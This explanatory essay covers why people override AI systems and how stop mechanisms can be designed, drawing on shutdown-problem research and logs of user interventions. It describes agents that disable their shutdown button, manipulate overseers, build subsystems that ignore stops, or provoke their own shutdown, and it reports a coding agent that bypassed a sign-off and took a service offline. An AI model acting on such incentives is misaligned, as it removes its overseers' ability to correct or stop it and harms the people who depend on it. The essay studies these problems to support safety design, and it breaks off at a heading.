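# Reasons for Overriding an AI and the Mechanism Each Requires

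## What an override is and the four reasons for one

An override is any human act that stops, corrects, redirects or replaces what an AI system is doing. Examples include a driver braking while the car parks itself and a programmer interrupting a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code on its own) to type new instructions. People override AI systems for at least four reasons: the system is making a mistake, somebody gave it the wrong objective, the person it serves has changed their mind, or someone else needs protection. Whether a single stop button can serve all four depends on what the system must do during and after the stop in each case.

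An override has two parts, a halt and a follow-up. In the halt, the system stops its current action. In the follow-up, it resumes, undoes what it did, plans again, receives a new objective or stays off. An off-switch is a single control that only halts the system, so the follow-up requires other means. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight rule of the EU's AI Act, makes a similar distinction. It gives the overseer of a high-risk system the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and a separate power to press a stop button that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". A system in a safe state can remain stopped without causing harm.

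Some writers use narrower terms than "override". *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) reserves "intervention" for a temporary change, after which the automation takes over again, and distinguishes it from an emergency shutdown and from reconfiguring the system. All three count as overrides, and they differ mainly in what happens afterward.

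The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the system acts and whose instructions it should follow. A third party is anyone else the system affects. Either may carry out an override.

### One robot, four stops

Suppose a warehouse robot carries boxes from a loading dock to the shelves. Its objective is the result it works towards, such as having every box on its proper shelf by evening. A reward function is a rule that states an objective formally by assigning numbers to outcomes, for example one point for each box on the proper shelf and minus ten for each broken one. The robot's policy is a rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. It might drive on if the aisle is clear and return to the charger if the battery is low. A policy can be good or bad at achieving an objective, whether or not the objective itself is good.

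An agent error is an action that serves the objective badly even though the objective itself is right, as when the robot misreads a label and takes a box to the wrong shelf. A misspecified objective is one that differs from what the manager wanted, so that pursuing it well gives bad results. For example, if the manager told the robot to maximise boxes per hour, it might stack them in front of a fire exit because the shorter trip lets it move more boxes.

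The manager may also have a change of mind, in which a new wish replaces one that the robot understood correctly. For example, the robot is taking boxes to aisle four, as the manager asked, when a customer's phone call makes the manager want them at the dispatch dock instead. Finally, anyone may make a protective override to prevent harm to a third party. A bystander does this by pressing stop when a visitor steps into the robot's path, even if the robot is carrying the right box by the right route.

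In all four cases, somebody presses the same red button. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's emergency-stop standard, sets the design rules for such buttons. One human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which overrides all the machine's other functions and lasts until someone resets it by hand. Its purpose is to avert hazards to people and damage to machinery or work in progress. A manager who has merely changed her mind has none of these reasons, and she presses the button because it is the nearest control. The standard also tells designers to build the function so that nobody needs to weigh the consequences before pressing. That is sensible in an emergency, but it is also why a press carries so little information, since the robot receives the same signal in all four cases.

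How much this matters depends on what the robot does with the signal. Many proposals have the robot learn from it by Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of each hypothesis according to how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the robot is at a shelf and thinks there is a 20% chance that the shelf is the wrong one. The manager is watching, and she presses stop 90% of the time when the shelf is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. In 100 such cases, the shelf is wrong in 20, and she presses stop in 18 of them. The shelf is right in the other 80, and she presses stop in 4 of them. The shelf is wrong in 18 of the 22 cases where she presses stop, so a press should raise the robot's probability from 20% to 18/22, or about 82%.

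If the bystander presses because of the visitor, the figure should stay at 20%. Visitors wander into the robot's path equally often whether it is heading to a right shelf or a wrong one, so the press is no evidence about the shelf. A robot that applies the manager's numbers to the bystander's press will form a false belief, even though the stop worked.

### Four questions for each reason

For each reason, a designer has to settle four matters, the first of which is what must happen immediately. To protect the visitor, the robot has to stop before it reaches her. At the fire exit, stopping the robot does not help the people inside, because the boxes stay where they are. An abrupt stop can also cause harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, gives the example of process plants, where a sudden shutdown can cause the leak that the operators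 hoped to avoid.

The system must work out what to learn from each override. After the press at the wrong shelf, the robot could learn to read labels better, or only to avoid that shelf. After the press at the fire exit, it could learn that boxes by this door are bad, that blocked doors are bad, or that boxes per hour was the wrong measure of what the manager wanted. If the robot concludes after the phone call that it was wrong to go to aisle four, it may avoid aisle four next week, when the manager wants it to go there again.

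Overrides also differ in who may give them. Perez describes the red button beside an escalator, which anyone present may press without permission. People can also press it without cause, and the sudden stop can injure riders. Most managers would let a stranger halt the robot to save a visitor, but few would let the same stranger send the boxes to another dock. Yet if the robot learns from every press, a stranger who halts it also changes how it behaves later.

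The remaining question is what to do about the unfinished task, since the robot is still holding the box. Herrmann describes a driver who sees a group of preschoolers approaching, pauses the automatic parking until they have passed, and then lets the car continue. The manager at the fire exit, however, does not want the robot to carry on as before. Lawmakers have given this little thought. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

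Perez proposes four different questions: what can be interrupted, who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. These questions suit a regulator, who mainly needs to get the decision to stop right. A designer must also plan for what the machine believes after the stop, so learning has its own question here.

### Where the division comes from, and where it leaks

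The fourfold division is a tool for analysis, not an established standard. It starts from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a theoretical paper on AI shutdown whose opening sentence lists errors in a system's "beliefs, objective, or behavior" as grounds for corrective instruction. A misread label is an error of belief, and a dropped box is an error of behaviour. Both are agent errors because the objective behind them is sound. An error in the objective is misspecification. The sentence understandably doesn't cover the phone call or the visitor, since in both cases the robot may have made no error.

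Studies of people working with AI agents classify interventions differently. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people carry out web tasks with an agent and found three motives for stepping in: correcting errors, bringing the agent back to the user's preferences, and helping it past obstacles such as awkward menus. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, divides users' pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports, and counts interruptions separately. It also distinguishes "mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through a session, from "expert nitpickers", who correct the agent constantly but keep the same goal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons why people interrupt the company's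 coding agent. These include changed requirements, at 5%, but also slowness and the user having received enough help to go on alone.

That last reason does not fit well under any of the four. It could count as a change of mind only if the term were stretched, so the four reasons are not exhaustive. A more serious difference is that none of these lists has a heading for protecting third parties, probably because a person shopping or programming at a screen rarely sees anyone in the agent's way.

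*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents and found cases in which the harm reached people who had never used the agent. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. A classification based only on what users do would miss the customers who lost the service, because they had no dealings with the agent and no control for stopping it.

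The four categories also overlap. In the fire exit case, an objective that ignores bystanders is both misspecified and dangerous to others. Agent error, misspecified objective and change of mind describe where the problem lies, whereas a protective override is defined by whom it protects, so one press can easily fit one of the first three categories and also be protective. The visitor's and preschoolers' cases are unusually clear because nothing need be wrong with the machine.

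The other reasons can also be hard to tell apart. Herrmann imagines that the self-parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. The car may lack a sensor for such ground, it may misinterpret the data it has, or it may have no instruction to protect trees. The driver sees the same movement in each case and would stop it in the same way.

A change of mind is just as hard to distinguish from a badly stated wish. Some participants in the study by Huq and colleagues asked the agent to buy toothpaste and named a brand only after watching it head for a different one. They may have had that preference all along or formed it on seeing the alternative. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how web agents cope with interruptions and sorts users' messages into additions, revisions and retractions. It defines a revision as the repair of a request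 that was mistaken from the start, which, despite the title, is closer to a misspecified objective than to a change of mind.

The division is still useful when the reasons overlap. The robot at the fire exit is stopped both because people need the door now and because its objective will send it back there in an hour, so the stop must meet the requirements for both reasons.

### Three literatures and the reasons they have in mind

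A corrigible AI system tolerates or assists correction and shutdown, and does not manipulate the people who order them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* for AI systems that might become capable of resisting their programmers. They add that a corrigible system should repair its safety measures, or at least report that they have broken, and that any new systems it builds should be corrigible too. Their reason for correcting a system is a misspecified objective. Programmers are unlikely to state a complex goal perfectly at the first attempt, and a system with the wrong goal will usually achieve more of that goal if nobody corrects it. They use the shutdown button as a small model of this wider problem, and call shutdown a "brute form of correction". Carey and Everitt later turned a version of the idea into formal conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown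 problem* (2026) observes that different situations may call for different shutdown behaviour, and treats a button as only one way to request shutdown. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that AI agents' compliance varies with the reason given for the stop.

In an assistance game, a machine tries to serve a person's preferences, which it must infer from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this model to stopping a robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to press the switch. It is unsure what the plan is worth to the person and treats a press as evidence that the plan is bad, as the warehouse robot did with the manager's press. The concern is again a wrong objective, or more exactly a wrong estimate of what the person wants. The basic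 game doesn't cover a change of mind or a visitor in the aisle, because the person's preferences stay fixed and nobody else is present. It does raise the question of who should hold the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that if an autonomous car is driving a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Most of the evidence on physical takeovers comes from human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work with or near one another. Research on robot learning in this field usually deals with agent error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes methods in which an expert labels the situations a robot gets into, the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky, or a person takes the controls when the robot's policy performs poorly. Everyone involved agrees on the task, but the robot is not yet good at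 it. In *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on learning from such interventions, eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Other research in the field concerns the people around the robot. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), a review, distinguishes collaborators, observers, coworkers and bystanders. Bystanders, such as the visitor in the warehouse, share neither the robot's task nor its goal but occupy part of its workspace. They need to know where the robot is about to move, both to avoid a collision and to feel safe.

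## Making a stop work whatever the reason

A robot that receives the same stop signal for a misread label, a blocked fire exit, a phone call and a visitor cannot tell from the signal why it is being stopped. One response is to make the robot stop whenever someone presses the button, whatever the reason, and let people decide what happens next. In a simple machine, an engineer can do this by wiring the button to the power supply. Soares and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult once a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building other systems that have no button.

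### Why an agent may gain from preventing or causing a stop

Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point for each box on the proper shelf and expects to shelve 40 more today. There is an even chance that the manager will press stop before the robot shelves any of them, so its expected score is 20. Disabling the button would take as long as shelving five boxes and would raise its expected score to 35. A robot that always picks the action with the highest expected score will disable the button. It will do this even if it has no fear of death, because a stop would lower its score and it has a way to affect the stop.

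With different scoring, the robot gains by causing a stop. If it loses ten points for each broken box and earns nothing for shelved ones, its best possible score is zero, and it can be sure of that score only if it is switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the general case, which Martin and colleagues worked out in 2016. If an agent's reward is zero in a shutdown state and negative everywhere else, the agent will seek shutdown immediately if it can.

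The robot's incentive to resist a stop depends partly on the reason for it. Correcting a misread label raises the robot's score, so a robot that understood this would have no reason to resist. But clearing the fire exit, sending the boxes to another dock and waiting for a visitor to pass all lower its score, because its objective includes none of them. A mechanism that worked only when the stop improved the robot's score would therefore cover little besides agent error.

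Soares and colleagues set four conditions for a corrigible system that rule out such resistance. The system must accept correction and shutdown, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and keep itself and any systems it creates open to correction. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to break these conditions than penalise each forbidden act, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will search for ways of doing so that the penalty's definition misses. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

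### How few assumptions it takes

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that the incentive follows from rather modest assumptions. In his model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Preventing lowers the probability of a press, causing raises it, and neither changes anything else. Talk of what the agent "prefers" is shorthand for how it acts. Thornley's first theorem assumes six things about these preferences:

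- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
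- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

According to the theorem, an agent of this kind will reliably try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens with one. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of carrying on if it leaves the button alone and a 90% chance if it interferes. If it prefers carrying on, the last assumption implies that it prefers the 90% chance, and the third implies that having to interfere does not deter it.

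An agent with no preference either way would escape this result, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such an agent is hard to build. The theorem adds the assumption of completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Imagine an agent that gathers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. That allows indifference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, and in the remaining pairs, at least 30, the agent has something to gain from changing the length.

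A third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent a shutdown. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 at this one will give up the 50 if it can use the time to prevent a shutdown at the next step. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

To be sure that an agent will not tamper with its shutdown button, a designer has to make at least one of the assumptions false. Training the agent to dislike tampering would make the third false, but Thornley doubts that this can give assurance. Trainers can punish an agent for blocking the button, but it might also make threats, build a decoy button or enlist other agents to block it. Nobody can yet tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion or only a list of forbidden acts. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it finds an unusually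 large opportunity.

### Compensating the agent for the stop

Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues take from Armstrong, pays the agent for what it loses. A fixed payment would not work. If it is too low, the agent gains by preventing the press, and if it is too high, the agent gains by provoking one, perhaps by doing damage until somebody reaches for the button. The payment has to vary with the agent's situation. Let N be the agent's score for its normal task, S its score for shutting down properly, and a the action it takes before anyone decides whether to press. Its total score is then N if nobody presses and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

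f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The first term is the normal score the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button. The second is the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. If the robot expects 40 points from an undisturbed day and 5 from shutting down properly, the compensation is 35, so it expects 40 whether or not somebody presses the button. Disabling the button would use up the time for five boxes and lower both totals to 35, so the robot leaves it alone. The formula doesn't include the reason for the press. Thornley notes that such agents violate his first assumption, since the correcting term changes with the situation.

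Soares and colleagues found two serious failures. The first is that the agent has no incentive to make the machines it builds or programs obey the stop button. Suppose it is writing software for some forklifts, and a version that obeys the button takes a minute longer to write. The agent will not write that version. Forklifts that ignore the button would lower S, but the compensation rises by exactly as much, so the agent loses nothing. This is true however dangerous the forklifts are and however little extra time the obedient version takes.

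In the second failure, the agent presses its own button to avoid bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press, a] is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. In general, it plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it treats arranging a press after bad luck as a way of preventing the bad luck.

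Carey and Everitt describe a later variant called causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent considers one world in which somebody orders a shutdown and another in which nobody does, adds its scores in the two, and ignores any effect it might have on which one occurs. It therefore prepares for a shutdown and avoids creating machines that cannot obey a shutdown order. It still has no incentive to keep people properly informed, so they may not order a shutdown when they should.

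### Keeping stops out of what the agent learns

An agent that learns by trial and error can pick up the same incentive from experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can stay in a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1.0. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns 0. A naive learner values going out at 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so it stays in even on dry days. The person only wanted to keep the robot out of the rain, but has taught it to avoid the more important job.

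Orseau and Armstrong first change how the robot's records represent a stop. They treat it as an action that the person temporarily imposes, as if the robot had chosen to stop, rather than as something that happens to the robot. They then ask which learning rules can cope with actions that the learner would not have chosen.

Many such rules keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that follows from each action in each situation. After every step, the learner moves the estimate for its latest action towards a target. Two well-known rules differ in that target:

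- Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest Q-value among the actions available next
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes next

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, but we can ignore it here. Once outside, the robot can carry a box for a reward of 1.0 or stop for a reward of 0. The person makes it stop on half its trips. Q-learning values the trip by the better of the two actions, 1.0, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa values it by the action the robot actually takes next, which averages 0.5, so the robot stays in.

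Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including the stops people impose. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one. Their proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so people cannot interrupt it every time from the start.

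Off-policy learning alone is not enough. Q-learning will also arrive at 0.5 if the robot's records show that it tried to carry a box and ended up indoors with nothing. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in a simulation in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent had to reach a goal through a corridor, where it had a 50% chance of being interrupted and held until the episode ended. It could also take a longer path over a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, an on-policy learner, learned to use the button. Rainbow, an off-policy learner, ignored the button, but only because the researchers had changed the program to record the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed.

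An agent can also do worse by ignoring how it actually behaves. In another of these simulations, a flask of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent move at random most of the time, so it struggles to reach a gold coin. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated its future reward as if it would walk straight to the gold afterwards. A version of Rainbow using Sarsa's rule learned to avoid the flask.

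Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function. If so, the robot can safely ignore the stop when learning, because it can learn what it needs to know from the rewards. This works for the rain and for the visitor in the aisle, whose presence is not evidence about the shelf. The assumption fails at the fire exit, where the reward for boxes per hour is itself at fault and the stop may be the only sign of it. A safely interruptible robot learns to act as if it will not be interrupted again, so it will halt each time it is stopped but keep going back to the fire exit.

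### No preference about when the run ends

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the sequence of events in one run, up to shutdown. A POST robot prefers shelving 40 boxes in an eight-hour run to shelving 30, and prefers shelving 20 boxes in a four-hour run to shelving 10. It has no preference between any four-hour run and any eight-hour run.

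This differs from rating the two lengths equally. If the robot were indifferent between 20 boxes in four hours and 40 in eight, one extra box in the longer run would make it prefer that run and give it a reason to prevent the stop. A robot with a gap in its preferences would still have no preference after the extra box was added. Similarly, someone who cannot decide between two careers usually remains undecided if one offers slightly more pay.

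Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility as though it could not change its chance of being shut down at any given moment, so it uses no resources to prevent or cause a shutdown. It can still plan for a possible shutdown, whereas an agent with utility indifference plans as if the chance of one were zero.

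Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward function for training such agents. It gives less reward for a run length the more often the agent has already chosen that length, so the agent does best by varying the length at random and working well within each one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by David Thorstad, describes how Cullen and colleagues applied this method in 2026 to agents that collect coins on small grids. They measured neutrality as −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), where p(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two possible lengths, the maximum is 1, reached when both are equally likely. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could collect in a run of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

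### Agents whose goal is shutdown

The first theorem also implies that an agent that prefers shutdown will try to bring it about. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2025) explores how developers could use this tendency, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a version in which shutdown is the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. An agent too weak to reach its off-switch does best by working, while one that turns out to be stronger than its developers expected switches itself off. Developers could also make shutdown the only goal and offer it as a reward for finished work.

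Conitzer places the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, and puts the off-switch between the inner and outer walls. Developers make the inner wall weak on purpose, so that an agent with any dangerous ability can get through it. For example, visiting a particular public web page could trigger the shutdown. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the web would use it to switch itself off before doing anything else.

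A warehouse robot with this goal that could not reach the button itself might drive at a visitor so that a bystander would press it. Soares and colleagues warned of this kind of behaviour when they required that an agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. Conitzer recognises related dangers, such as an agent that creates other AI systems to make sure it stays off. He proposes making the harmless way to reach the switch the easiest one.

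He also lists the assumptions that a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which a system can get through the inner wall. Developers must test a system between the two levels before they build anything stronger. That system must choose to leave and press the button at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and the last may be the hardest to rely on, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to thicken the wall. He therefore offers the idea as an addition to other safety methods. The button also responds only to the agent's abilities, so it doesn't help when the manager changes her mind or a visitor steps into the aisle.

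### When stopping leaves people better off

A working button is of little use if nobody presses it at the right time, or if the stop itself causes harm. Carey and Everitt deal with both problems by defining three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the system and any agents it has created shut down with certainty.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they should expect stopping to be better than letting the system continue. The system must act in a way that ensures this, for instance by not deceiving them.
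- Caution: stopping the system never leaves the person, on average, below a neutral level of utility, which Carey and Everitt set at zero.

They then prove that a system that meets all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that the person's expected utility is at least zero. The proof divides the person's possible situations into two groups. In the first, stopping would be better than continuing, so a vigilant person requests a stop, an obedient system carries it out, and the person gets the value of stopping. In the second, the system's behaviour is worth at least as much as stopping. Overall, the person therefore does at least as well as if the system always stopped, and the caution condition requires that always stopping be worth at least zero.

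For example, suppose the manager neither gains nor loses anything when she stops the robot. If she lets it run, she gains 10 on 80 shifts in 100 and loses 50 on the other 20. If she never stops it, she loses an average of 2 per shift. If she stops it on the bad shifts and it obeys, she gains an average of 8 per shift. Now suppose the robot has made itself so indispensable that she loses 60 whenever she stops it. She is right to let it run even on the bad shifts, so she is back to losing 2 per shift, even though she is vigilant and the robot is obedient. The caution condition rules this out.

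Caution also depends on what counts as shutting down. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown signal arrives while it is constructing a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it takes the structure down first, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days.

Carey and Everitt prove that if the system is obedient and the person is vigilant, the person does at least as well with the system as by shutting it down. The proof does not depend on why the person wants to stop the system. It holds even if the person's values change, as long as the change does not make them less vigilant.

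Protective overrides are different because the utility in the proof is that of the person who gives the instructions. If the manager does not care about the fire exit, boxes stacked in front of it do not reduce her utility. She can be vigilant in the technical sense without ever pressing stop, and the robot still counts as beneficial under the proof. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that users may make harmful requests, and say that designers must then restrict the users' control.

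A designer also can't program the three conditions directly into a machine. Vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility, and a designer who knew that utility could have the system maximise it, with much less need for instructions. The conditions are more useful as a standard for judging other methods. Carey and Everitt apply this standard to utility indifference and causal indifference, and find that both succeed only under strong assumptions. One is that an agent with no incentive to influence the order will leave the person vigilant.

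### Thorstad's objections and some replies

Thorstad mainly disputes the argument that AI threatens human survival because people could not shut it down, but some of his objections also matter for ordinary overrides. He argues that a designer should specify shutdown behaviour for stated circumstances, since the right behaviour may differ between them. He also drops Thornley's requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, because it might be good for an agent to encourage people to stop it if its actions were about to lead to a catastrophe.

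Thornley could reply that somebody has to judge whether the circumstances apply. If the agent does, the stop depends on the same judgement that people may be trying to correct. A rule that covers every press is also easier to test. The reply is less convincing where a sudden stop is dangerous, as in a process plant, but a designer can still require a stop on every press and specify a different safe state for each situation.

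Thorstad also objects that Thornley's model leaves out the information a request gives the agent. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent that would otherwise prefer to keep running may prefer to stop when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing will have bad results. An agent that cares about human wishes will also distinguish tampering with a button from tampering with it after a request to stop, which violates Thornley's third assumption.

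This shows that the first theorem does not by itself predict resistance to a clear request. But the theorem applies to whatever preferences the agent has after hearing the request, so an agent that still prefers to continue will interfere. Soares and colleagues add that an agent can understand that its programmers meant to give it a different goal but resist the change anyway, because it rates outcomes by its current goal. Thorstad anticipates such replies and answers that they assume an agent badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. He says this assumption needs its own defence.

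How the stop arrives matters to a designer because a spoken request with reasons gives the agent much more information than a bare button press. If a bystander presses the button to save a visitor, the robot may draw the wrong conclusion about the shelf. An agent that stops only because the request has persuaded it, like the robot in the off-switch game, will carry on when it is not persuaded.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that POST makes agents perform worse. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five, which gives it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the longer run offers. If the short run yields 1 coin and the long run yields 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. Both get the maximum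 usefulness score, because that measure only compares runs of the same length.

Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They could answer that their aim requires the agent to forgo some coins, since an agent that will prolong its run to collect more coins also has a reason to resist a stop. In many jobs the loss may be small, because people can set the working hours themselves. It is greater where the agent has to keep itself going. A warehouse robot that treated a flat battery as the end of its run would have no reason to return to the charger, so its designer would have to schedule the charging or count only a human stop as the end.

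## Finding out why a person intervened

A robot can stop every time someone presses the button without knowing why they pressed it, but it needs the reason to choose the right next step. It should reread a misread label, wait for a new destination after the phone call, and carry on with the same box once the visitor has passed. Either the robot has to work out the reason or a person has to supply it.

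### Diagnosing a single press

Suppose the warehouse staff have recorded why somebody pressed stop each of the last 1,000 times (the numbers are invented). The robot had made an error in 500 cases and had the wrong objective in 200. The manager had changed her mind in 200, and somebody was protecting a third party in 100. If the robot knows only that somebody has pressed stop, these shares are its best estimates of how likely each reason is, so it should assign a 50% probability to an error.

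The AI can make a better guess by considering what it was doing when the person pressed the button. Today it is taking boxes to aisle four, as it has often done without anyone stopping it. People rarely press the button over an error or a wrong objective during such a routine job, because somebody would probably have objected on an earlier trip. But a phone call or a visitor can prompt a press at any time.

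| Reason | Past presses | Share that came during a routine job | Presses during routine jobs | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.21 |
| Misspecified objective | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Change of mind | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 0.50 |
| Protective override | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.21 |

Each probability in the last column is the number of routine-job presses for that reason divided by 240, the total for all four reasons. A change of mind has replaced error as the most likely reason, but a robot that acts on this guess will still be wrong half the time.

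More evidence would help the robot infer why the person intervened. Suppose its camera detects a person in its path in 90% of protective presses and 10% of the others. That is 45 of the 50 protective presses and 19 of the other 190. If the camera detects someone now, the probability that the override was protective rises to 45/64, or about 70%.

The result also depends on how common each reason is. If errors made up 65% of all presses and changes of mind only 5%, the probability that a press during a routine job came from a change of mind would be 18% instead of 50%. The result depends just as much on whether anyone was watching the earlier trips. If nobody was, perhaps 40% of the presses for errors and wrong objectives would come during routine jobs, and error would again be the most likely reason, at 44%.

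### The reasons people record

Designers can replace some of these invented numbers with records of how people use AI agents. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, its coding agent. The company used its model Claude to examine each interruption along with the surrounding session and group similar reasons. CowCorpus, the data behind the study of web tasks by Huq and colleagues, is much smaller, with 20 tasks from each of 20 people. Half the tasks came from a standard test, and participants chose the rest. The researchers worked out people's motives from their notes and comments but did not count how often each motive occurred.

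Neither group used the four reasons, so the matches below are approximate.

| Why people stepped in | Share of interruptions | Closest of the four reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: to supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Agent error or misspecified objective |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Agent error in some cases |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | None |
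| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | None |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Change of mind |
| Huq and colleagues: to correct a mistake or break a loop | Not counted | Agent error |
| To bring the agent back to their preferences | Not counted | Agent error, misspecified objective or change of mind |
| To help with an awkward page or take control early | Not counted | Agent error in some cases |

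The largest category is also hard to divide. A developer who tells the agent which database a project uses is correcting its belief, while one who explains that speed matters more than tidy code is correcting its objective. The preference category in CowCorpus has the same problem. If a user asked for shoes under $100 and the agent ignored the limit, the agent made an error. But some users named a toothpaste brand late, which could reflect a misspecified objective or a change of mind.

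Some people intervene without objecting to anything the agent did. A developer who wants to test the code personally only needs the agent to stay out of the way. Somebody who solves a captcha (a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs) is helping the agent past an obstacle and expects it to continue. Anthropic's listed categories account for only 68% of interruptions, so nearly a third had other reasons.

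Users appear to change their minds fairly rarely in software work. In their separate collection of coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues classed the user as a mind changer in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code and in 8.0% of the others. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 5%, which is a share of interruptions rather than sessions. All three are well below the 20% in the warehouse example.

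No category in either list is about protecting third parties. The closest comes from *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers and let them choose several reasons for stepping in. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), but 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The survey did not separate commands that might delete a customer's data from those that might delete only the developer's own files.

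If a designer took the starting probabilities straight from the logs, this gap would set the probability of protection to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence, so it would stay at zero even if the camera showed a visitor directly in front of the robot. The designer has to set a minimum probability for protection by hand, or estimate it from incident reports and from places where agents work near other people.

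Even a full written record often leaves the cause of an intervention unclear. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against a coding agent, and to label what had gone wrong. The model could not determine the cause in 27% of the episodes, and in about half of those where the agent had written faulty code. Two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes and agreed on the cause in only 65. They could read what the developers had written, whereas a robot gets no explanation when someone presses its stop button.

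### Whether silence means approval

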